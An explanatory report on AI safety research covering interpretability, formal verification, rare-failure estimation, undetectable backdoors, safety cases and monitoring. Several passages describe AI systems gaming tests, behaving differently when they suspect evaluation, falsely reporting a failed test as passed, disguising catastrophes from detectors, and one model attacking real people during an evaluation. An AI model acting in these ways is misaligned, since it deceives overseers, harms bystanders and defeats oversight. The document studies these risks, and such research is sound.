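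A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This suggests two ways the model could fail. If the cutoff is 0.15, ten tokens with two open brackets average 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested, but if the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model treats it as flat. The model can also mistake a flat list for a nested one when the list follows a comment with an unmatched bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed both failures in the full model, and found that long lists also cause errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

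The researchers used the mechanism to predict which new inputs would cause errors, which is the kind of prediction a safety argument needs. But the explanation covers only a small part of what these components do. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also say that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test than fixing the other parts at their averages.

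In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many of the nonzero weights have an explanation that holds for all the text the model handles. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe where its removal changed the transformer's predictions. For example, one weight mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the description said it mattered. The description passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight only in all other places undid at most 25%.

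| Model | Nonzero weights with a description that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best case about 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Each description covers when a weight matters but not what it contributes, and the researchers tested it on the same kind of text they used to find it.

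Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. At a fixed size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but makes worse predictions. Increasing the model's size can improve both, but they have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that nobody will be able to train frontier models this way or use the method to fully explain one.

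They suggest two ways around this. One is to study sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in larger ordinary models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations, and limit the sparse model to a narrow but important area such as deception. In an early test on quotation marks, changing the sparse model's representation of the quote type and translating the change back made the ordinary model switch its prediction. In this second approach, the sparse model would be another replacement model, with its own error term. Splitting the original model's weights into simpler pieces, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, would avoid a second model.

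### Would automated proof search help?

AI systems might take over writing compact proofs, since they can now write very long proofs that a computer checks step by step. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models are making it feasible to verify software formally at a much larger scale. Automated search suits this work because the checker rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof.

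However, a search for a proof can succeed only if a proof exists. If a network fails on one input in a million, there is no proof that it never fails. If it always succeeds but handles each input differently, every proof may be too long to write or check. Ordinary software is usually easier to prove correct, because a programmer had reasons to expect it to work and a proof can follow them. Training selects a network for its results, whether or not there is a simple reason for them.

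The published results suggest that writing the proofs is only part of the difficulty. An AI system would still have to deal with structureless noise. In the crosscoder study, the main obstacle is that errors multiply from layer to layer, and a better proof writer would face the same problem unless it found a different kind of argument.

Automation could help much more where a short argument exists but people have missed it. The 432-weight network may be such a case, and a failed search would not rule this out, because it might simply not have found the argument. An automated search could also retrain networks and check whether the bound improves, to find ones that are easier to prove things about.

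A short description of a network is sometimes useless. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any human games, so the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed together determine every weight. But learning anything about the network from this description would require repeating the training. ARC currently guesses that a good explanation is a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

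### Christiano's two bets

Two industry teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now prefers work likely to improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the team wants to monitor the models' activations directly.

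ARC still pursues the ambitious goal. Paul Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he writes that the plan depends mainly on two bets.

The first bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. For example, someone who simulates billiard balls might expect them to spread evenly over the table but find that they collect on one side. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the cause well enough for their predictions to match the experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a form of this belief the "no coincidence principle". Language models are a clear exception so far. People can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analyzing its weights. Christiano thinks this is only because the model is so much more complex,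 and that the first bet is very likely correct.

The history of mathematics may make Christiano's bet look safer than it is, since people tend to keep studying the phenomena they can explain. The bet is also on estimates rather than proofs. A good estimate can exist without a proof, as for the digits of π, so the short proofs that Gross and colleagues want may not exist even if Christiano is right.

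The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, now finds far more complex ones. Christiano hopes it could find the explanations too, if researchers knew how to set up the search. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%.

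The 432-weight network is discouraging on this point. Training found its weights automatically, but people have worked hard on them without finding a full explanation. Those people searched largely by hand, so a fair test would need an automated search for explanations, which ARC has yet to build. The most important question is whether the compute needed for that search would grow much faster than the compute needed for training.

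Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, the low end of the 10–20% that Matolcsi heard from ARC staff in 2025. The goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, to do this for networks trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about their behavior that sampling cannot answer.

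He considers the work worthwhile at these odds because he sees it as a backup. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He expects ARC's work to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

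## Conclusions about untested inputs

Every failure rate is defined over an input distribution, whether a developer got the rate by sampling, heuristic estimation or proof. After release, users' inputs follow a different distribution, so what the earlier rate implies about them depends on how much the two distributions differ.

### When inputs become likelier

Call the original distribution D, and suppose the inputs on which the network fails have a total probability of p under D. Suppose also that no input is more than r times likelier in use than it was under D. The new failure rate is the sum of the failing inputs' new probabilities, and each of these is at most r times the old one. Therefore

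new failure rate ≤ r × p

If the original failure rate p is one in a million and no input becomes more than r = 1,000 times more likely, the new failure rate is at most one in a thousand. It reaches that limit if every failing input becomes 1,000 times more likely, which is roughly what an attacker tries to arrange.

The ratio r has to cover every input, and it grows quickly with length. Suppose a prompt consists of 100 independently chosen words, and some words are 1.1 times as likely in use as in testing. A prompt made up entirely of those words is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely in use, so a tested rate of one in a million guarantees only that the rate in use is at most about 1.4%. With 200 words, r is about 190 million and the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

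Suppose 1% of the new inputs could never occur under D. No value of r covers them, so the old result gives no information about them. The calculation still works for the other 99%, so in the first example the overall failure rate is at most 1% + 0.1% = 1.1%. More testing under D can reduce the 0.1% but not the 1%. Prompts dated 2024 were inputs of this kind for anyone who tested Hubinger's model only on prompts dated 2023.

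A developer can respond by choosing a wider D. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest a distribution that gives every possible real input some probability, however small. In a 2025 talk, Hilton described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not fool it, because other details would look wrong. But a tester could randomize the president's name and many other details, hoping that a few of the articles would be convincing.

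Widening D makes r finite but may make it very large. If r is a billion, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a thousand requires p to be at most one in a trillion. By the rule of three, showing this takes about three trillion trials without a failure. Strange inputs also produce strange outputs, so Wu and Hilton add that a catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model could not cause one by accident.

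### Re-weighting a proof

A proof that splits the inputs into cases doesn't need r, because it weights each case's worst loss by how often the case occurs:

average loss ≤ w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

Here bᵢ is the proved bound for case i and wᵢ is the share of inputs that fall into it. For a new distribution, the prover changes the shares and keeps everything else. In an invented example with three cases:

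| Case | Proved worst loss | Share under D | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 95% | 60% |
| Unusual | 0.5 | 4% | 30% |
| Rare | 5 | 1% | 10% |
| Bound on the average loss | | 0.165 | 0.71 |

The bound is more than four times looser in use, although the network is the same. The network's real loss on the rare case might be 0.1. A prover with limited compute has little reason to tighten the bound on a case that makes up 1% of the inputs, and the looseness has a large effect only when that case becomes common. Gross told Filan that the same strategy also covers claims that no bad input exists. Such a claim depends entirely on the worst case, where the bound is 5.

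This works even for a case with zero probability under D, as long as the proof includes it. The Max-of-K proof for lists of four numbers, for example, does not cover lists of five. For text, each additional token multiplies the number of possible inputs by the vocabulary size, so a prover has to use very broad cases, each likely to contain some input that is hard to bound.

### Estimating rare failures

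Without a proof, r × p is usually useful only when p is far too small to measure by sampling. *Low-probability estimation* is the problem of estimating such a p, given a model and precise definitions of the input distribution and the bad output.

Wu and Hilton tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. The "bad output" was an arbitrary token that the model would rarely choose. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to estimate such small probabilities.

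| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token-gradient importance sampling | Makes tokens likelier if they tend to raise the target's score | Better of the top two on smaller models |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | Moves from input to input, replacing one token at a time and favoring high target scores | Better of the top two on larger models |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Splits the final activations into two parts and recombines them | Third |
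| Gaussian logit difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score | Barely better than guessing a constant |

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution that makes the bad output more common, then weights each result to correct for the change. If a failing input has probability one in a billion under D and one in a thousand under the new distribution, each appearance counts as one millionth of a failure. The Metropolis–Hastings version adapts a technique that attackers use to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

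Quadratic logit decomposition generates synthetic activations instead of searching for failing inputs. It divides the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, assumes the parts are independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking each pair.

The black-box methods, which search for inputs that produce the output, therefore beat the white-box methods, which extrapolate from internal values. All but the weakest clearly beat ordinary sampling. Hilton called the labels somewhat arbitrary, since the black-box methods use gradients computed through the network, and the best white-box method reads only its last layer. The setting was also easy for a search, because a single token is a much simpler target than a harmful plan carried out over many steps.

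The ranking also depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's score gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 to one that is ten times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new family of scores, on the grounds that underestimates miss real failures while overestimates waste auditing effort. It also breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with probability one in a billion might consist of nine successive steps, each with probability one in ten given the step before.

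No known practical search can find some failures. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit string, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string. If a model computed SHA-256, importance sampling would find no input that produces a given output and would estimate the output's probability as 0. Someone who read the mechanism could treat the output as random and estimate 1 in 2²⁵⁶. ARC hopes to use such reasoning to select models for which it can find no explanation of how a catastrophe could happen, even hypothetically.

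So far the best evidence that tail probabilities can be estimated from a network's weights comes from wide random networks. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of their networks, which were 256 neurons wide, so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the probability of a rare event. Their algorithm used about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 samples. Sampling on that budget does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. At probabilities around 1 in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was under 30%, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to around 1 in 57 million.

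This reverses the ranking in Wu and Hilton's experiments, but only for networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Wu and colleagues expect trained networks, and networks chosen by an adversary, to require a record of how the weights came about.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Better estimators also can't remove some limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with the key get an application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as to the last digits of the requested amount.

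Goldwasser and colleagues' first method for planting a backdoor works on any model and relies on digital signatures, which let a computer verify who wrote a message. Someone who can only run the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ, but someone who read the weights might notice the added machinery. In the second method, the company training the model follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored network from one trained without tampering, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer.

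Undetectability requires the triggering inputs to be extremely rare under D, so p is almost zero and every average over D looks excellent. The key holder can send only triggering inputs, which makes r enormous.

The result also limits what a prover can do. Suppose an efficient program certifies that no small change to an input can fool a network, and its certificates are always correct. It could never certify a backdoored network, because small changes to inputs can fool one. If it often certified honest networks, it would distinguish the two kinds, which the theorem rules out. So for any training procedure that allows such a backdoor, the program can certify almost no honest networks.

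Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that, in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider could efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. Their own backdoor is a secret list of numbers that the trainer can add to any input while barely changing the output. In one demonstration, a network placed a visibly altered picture of a boot much closer to the original than to a picture of another boot. Every network of this type contains such pairs, but finding them isn't feasible without the list. The weights of a backdoored network follow almost the same distribution as those of an honestly trained one, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps to tell them apart.

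The theorem covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers never stretch or shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models train their first layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A 2024 construction covers some language models by using program obfuscation, which scrambles code so that a reader learns nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this construction as far from practical, and even its honest models have to contain scrambled circuits.

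A defender might do better by examining inputs as they arrive instead of certifying the whole network. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyze this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that differs from the original on the trigger but on almost no other inputs.
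4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, it can win reliably whenever the two functions differ on few enough inputs, given the complexity of the class they come from. An efficient defender can also win if the class is efficiently learnable from examples. But if the functions can be any circuits of reasonable size, obfuscation defeats every efficient defender, under cryptographic assumptions. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, are easier to defend. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input in about the time it takes to run the tree.

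These worst-case results rule out any method that efficiently exposes hidden behavior in the finished weights of every possible network, but they don't imply that ordinary training produces weights whose hidden behavior is hard to expose.

### Watching the weights form

ARC doesn't want its method to depend on ordinary training being harmless, so it plans to record structure as training forms it. ARC's 2026 overview adds that the estimator would learn each fact as the model does. If a model's harmful plan relied on chemistry that no human knows, the estimator would have learned that chemistry too.

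Watching a model's training avoids the obstacle of finished weights but requires access that many people don't have. A bank that buys a trained model, for example, can't go back and watch its training. The watching also has to cover the initial random numbers, because Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor requires tampering only with those. They suggest that the customer supply the numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them jointly, so that only one server needs to be honest.

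### Tests that a model recognizes

The input distribution can change without an attacker. A model that can tell tests from ordinary use may behave differently in the two cases, and the test results then apply only to inputs that look like tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a similar model acts on that suspicion and never has it in ordinary use. If it passes 10,000 alignment tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate in testing. But only 400 of those tests would be free of suspicion, so the bound for ordinary use is 3/400, or 0.75%. This is the r × p bound with r = 25, and it assumes that those 400 tests otherwise resemble real use. The 96% figure measures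 how often the model raised the possibility, not how often it acted on it. Real requests may also raise the suspicion, which would lower r.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 did so in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial environment.

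Internal evidence could help because it can show which tests a model treated as tests. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioral audits, and a judge scored them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readings connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A developer could in principle separate these transcripts and re-weight them, much as a prover re-weights cases. The developer would also need to know how the awareness changed each choice, and cheema argues that Anthropic's published assessment offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change.

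A model's belief that it is being tested could make it behave better or worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people who had no part in the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in cases where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model may therefore behave worse when it believes it is in a test, and it may believe this when the people are real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

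## Verified properties and safety properties

Even a proof that covers every input a network will ever receive helps with safety only if the property it proves matters for safety. So far, researchers have proved narrow properties, such as accuracy bounds for tiny transformers (Gross and colleagues) and error bounds for replacement layers (Ladner and Althoff). Older verification methods bound how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. But people deciding whether to release a model want to know whether it will deceive its users, sabotage its developer's work or help someone cause mass harm.

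### From an internal signal to a safe outcome

Suppose a developer finds a feature that seems to track deception, and proves that it never rises above some threshold. Getting from that proof to a claim about safety takes four premises:

1. On every input in a set S, the feature stays below the threshold.
2. Whenever the model deceives someone, the feature rises above the threshold.
3. Every input the model receives after release belongs to S.
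4. If the model deceives nobody, its outputs cause no harm.

A proof can cover only parts of this argument.

| Premise | What a proof can cover | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The feature stays low on S | All of it, if the bound is tight enough | Evidence that the running system is the one in the proof |
| Deception always raises the feature | The link between the feature and a mathematical definition of deception | Agreement that the definition matches what people mean by deception |
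| Real inputs belong to S | That a filter blocks every input outside S | Evidence that S is broad enough for a useful product |
| Honest outputs cause no harm | What follows from an output within a mathematical model of the world | Evidence that the model describes the real world |

The safety argument requires that the feature be active whenever the text involves deception. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, which supports the converse, that the text involves deception whenever the feature is active. Similarly, the first researchers to study curve detectors correctly labeled the ones they found but missed others.

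The last premise is false as it stands, because an honest model can still give someone accurate instructions for making a weapon. The developer would need a separate argument for each kind of harm.

### A true certificate and a false report

In an invented example, an AI agent runs a software test and reports the result. Let r be 1 if the test failed and 0 if it passed, and let u be 1 if the user is hoping for good news and 0 otherwise. The network computes both values internally. Its score for reporting "passed" exceeds its score for reporting "failed" by

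3 − 5r + 4u

The developer has also found a deception feature and proved that it stays below 1 on every input.

| Test result | User hopes for good news | Lead of "passed" | Report | Deception feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | No | 3 | Passed | 0.1 |
| Passed | Yes | 7 | Passed | 0.2 |
| Failed | No | −2 | Failed | 0.2 |
| Failed | Yes | 2 | Passed | 0.3 |

The certificate is correct in all four cases. In the last one, the agent reports a pass even though its activations record a failure. This false report doesn't depend on the feature, which might be very good at recognizing stories about liars.

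No single part of the network looks suspicious. One value records the test result, another tracks what the user wants, and the false report comes from adding them up. An ARC researcher similarly argues that analyzing a model one neuron at a time would miss deception, because deception depends on how the parts interact. The researcher wants to break a model into simple, independent pieces that can't combine to produce a bad outcome.

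Training the model until the certificate holds could make things worse. Training would lower the feature's activation, but the certificate would be the same whether the model had become more honest or had started to deceive by a route that the feature doesn't track.

The developer would have found the fault by trying to prove a different property, that the agent reports "failed" whenever r = 1, because the proof would fail on the last row of the table. The developer can state this property exactly because a short program can compare the report with the test log. With a chatbot, the developer faces the specification problem. Nobody knows how to write a program that recognizes deception in open-ended conversation, so nobody can yet state the theorem the developer would want to prove.

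### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether an output meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that others can check. Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a powerful AI whose outputs reach the world only after passing this check, which doesn't require anyone to explain the AI's internals.

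Suppose an AI system proposes how to route electricity through a line that can carry 100 megawatts. The world model bounds the existing load between 60 and 80 megawatts, and the specification forbids overloading the line. If the AI proposes adding 15 megawatts, the load can't exceed 95, so the verifier approves the plan. If the AI proposes adding 30, the load could reach 110, so the verifier rejects the plan, even though it would be safe if the actual load were 65.

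Ammann also describes protections in case the world model is wrong. A monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when they differ. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the system will stay safe indefinitely. To stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, the verifier can require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

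### Can the world model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term, because proofs are about symbols and any model of the world is an approximation. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the Perseverance rover's landing software fail, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to programming. Removing all of that risk would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

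Dickson also considers a DNA synthesizer with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would mean simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body, and a multi-year project had mapped only a millionth of a human brain. For misinformation, it is unclear even how to specify the property to prove, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. A user who receives a proof about an online chatbot also can't tell whether the proof describes the system that is answering.

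Some of this criticism does not apply to the proposal. Dickson took its supporters to be promising a failure rate of zero, but Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to link a proof to a particular machine.

Ammann's main reply is that a world model can leave many things undetermined as long as it is *sound*, meaning that everything it implies is true. In the electricity example, the range of 60 to 80 megawatts is true but imprecise. For viruses, Ammann proposes modeling how each protein that a sequence encodes would interact with every protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether it could help a virus enter the cell. This check would not require simulating a body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

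This answers the objection about precision, but it leaves open whether the model includes every route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned another route, using gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. A check on viral entry doesn't cover that, or a virus that attacks crops. Dalrymple and co-authors also discussed a narrower goal, a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That is much easier to specify, but it wouldn't cover new pathogens.

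A commenter under Dickson's post showed that the difficulty isn't limited to biology. A programmer can specify that a program never leaks its own passwords, but it is far harder to specify that it never sends a sequence of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, because the specification would have to describe everything that might go wrong elsewhere. Steve Omohundro, whose earlier proposal with Max Tegmark was also criticized by Dickson, replied that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. He wants infrastructure that AI systems provably can't break into, which requires specifying only how the infrastructure should behave.

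A sound model can also be too cautious to be useful, much as a valid bound can be vacuous. One commenter on Ammann's reply dismissed the idea that useful sound models were feasible for such problems. Another asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, which an AI might exploit. Ammann doesn't claim to have one. She recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but considers it unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for a formal safety specification. Chatbots are the most common use of the language models whose internals researchers are trying to explain.

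### What has been built

ARIA, a UK government research funder, has run the Safeguarded AI program since mid-2024. The program originally aimed to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In 2025, ARIA canceled a planned strand of machine-learning research. Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

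Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the program's revised plan, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that strand into open-source tools for modeling and verification. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the program now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. These are useful goals, but a verified firewall would not test whether anyone can write a good enough world model for a general-purpose AI.

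Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Here Ammann partly concedes a point to Dickson, who expected AI to help much more with writing proofs than with modeling the world. ARIA is funding tools that look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can review what a large group of AI agents has produced.

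### A detector that a smarter model can fool

ARC's plan to estimate the probability of catastrophe requires what ARC calls a *catastrophe detector*, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. A developer might build the detector from a group of AI models that investigate each output for anything suspicious. The developer might then search for inputs that trigger the detector and train the original model to trigger it less often.

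ARC separates two problems with this scheme. One is calculating the detector's average output when catastrophes are rare, which ARC's work on estimation addresses. The other is that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. If a model caused a catastrophe on one input in 10,000 but disguised every one, a perfect estimator would correctly give 0 as the probability that the detector fires. Training could produce such a model, because disguising a catastrophe lowers the detector's output just as avoiding one does. An ARC researcher hopes that mechanistic anomaly detection, which is still only an idea, would solve this second problem.

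The same researcher lists "Aligned to What?" as an open question. The plan needs a mathematical function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores outputs or states of the world by how good they are. No short list of rules has captured morality, so current proposals rely on the user's own later judgment or the AI's guess about what an idealized version of the user would decide. The AI must improve the world, as judged by the user's eventual standards, without simply influencing the user to approve. The researcher considers this question the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and doesn't expect to be able to test solutions for years.

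Jason Gross is less worried about having an imperfect specification. In the interview with Filan, he suggested proving that a second model, which need not be very trustworthy, would call every output safe. If the proof were short enough, people could read it to learn why the outputs look safe, and perhaps find that the reason is bad. Filan said a compact proof would therefore be extremely powerful, and became more pessimistic about getting one. Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

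### Where narrow properties help

Proving a narrow property can sometimes rule out a much broader failure. Gross gives the example of a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run any code in the browser could make it print, so the proof also shows that no attacker can run arbitrary code there. The proof can't allow even very rare unwanted printing, because an attacker might be able to cause it on purpose.

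The deception certificate doesn't work this way, because a model can deceive without activating the feature. To get the same benefit, a developer would need to prove a property that any route to harm must violate. For example, a developer might run an AI agent on a machine that can reach the network only through a monitor, and prove that no program on the machine can bypass the monitor or change its code. That would rule out one kind of sabotage however the agent reasons, but the agent might still persuade the monitor to approve something harmful.

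There is evidence that this kind of verification holds up in practice. Formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, in an earlier program by DARPA, the US defense research agency. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software but argues that it can't replace work on AI safety.

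Verification could also protect a monitor that reads a model's activations. If a feature responds to a certain kind of dangerous request, a developer could try to prove that no rewording from a specified set lowers the feature's activation below the alarm threshold. Current bounds are far too loose for this in most cases, as Ladner and Althoff's results show, and even with a proof, an attacker could use a request outside the set.

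Where people need guarantees, Gross would prefer to prove things about an AI system's outputs. For example, a general coding model could write a small program for a critical task, and people could rely on a proof about that program instead of one about the model. Filan objected that airliners still have pilots, partly because takeoff and landing are hard to automate, so some high-stakes jobs may need a system too complicated to verify. Gross accepted that this was possible, and in that case would first simplify the system and learn how it works, then have an AI write a new version that uses the same principles but is easier to verify.

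## Interpretability evidence in release decisions

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose language model is safe, so developers have to weigh several weaker kinds of evidence when deciding whether to release one. In its published risk reports and *system cards* (documents that describe a new model and the tests it went through), Anthropic mostly uses interpretability to cross-check what behavioral tests and everyday use have already turned up.

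### Claims, arguments, evidence and conditions

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For a bridge, the claim might be that trucks of up to 40 tonnes can cross safely, and the evidence might be load tests and certificates for the steel. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for example that the tests stressed every beam that carries traffic. The case might also depend on conditions such as a speed limit and a yearly inspection. If the inspections stop, the case no longer holds, even if the test results are correct.

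Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this structure. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model as of July 15, 2026. Its first topic is misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model uses its access inside an organization to tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low and supports the rating with eight claims. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* summarizes the argument for each claim.

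| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of how well models act without being noticed |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known incidents look like overzealous attempts to finish a task |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned models, the training process and the alignment assessment |
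| 4. Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Similar evidence, with less confidence, and the many steps a model would have to get right |
| 5. Monitoring is likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably try more than once, and monitors would probably catch an attempt |
| 6. Catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be prevented | Anthropic is less confident here and relies more on Claim 3 |
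| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Anthropic's best effort to think of ways things could go wrong, which produced eight pathways |
| 8. Risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low | A capable backdoor would be hard to hide, and few people would want to plant one |

Many of these claims depend on the first. Anthropic often argues that it has seen no warning signs, which is informative only if a misaligned model would probably have shown some. Suppose we initially put the chance that a model is severely misaligned at 10%, and an aligned model would never trigger a warning. If a misaligned model would pass the checks 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If it would pass 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. The blog post welcomes the attempt to formalize the risks but calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy" for this kind of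 reason.

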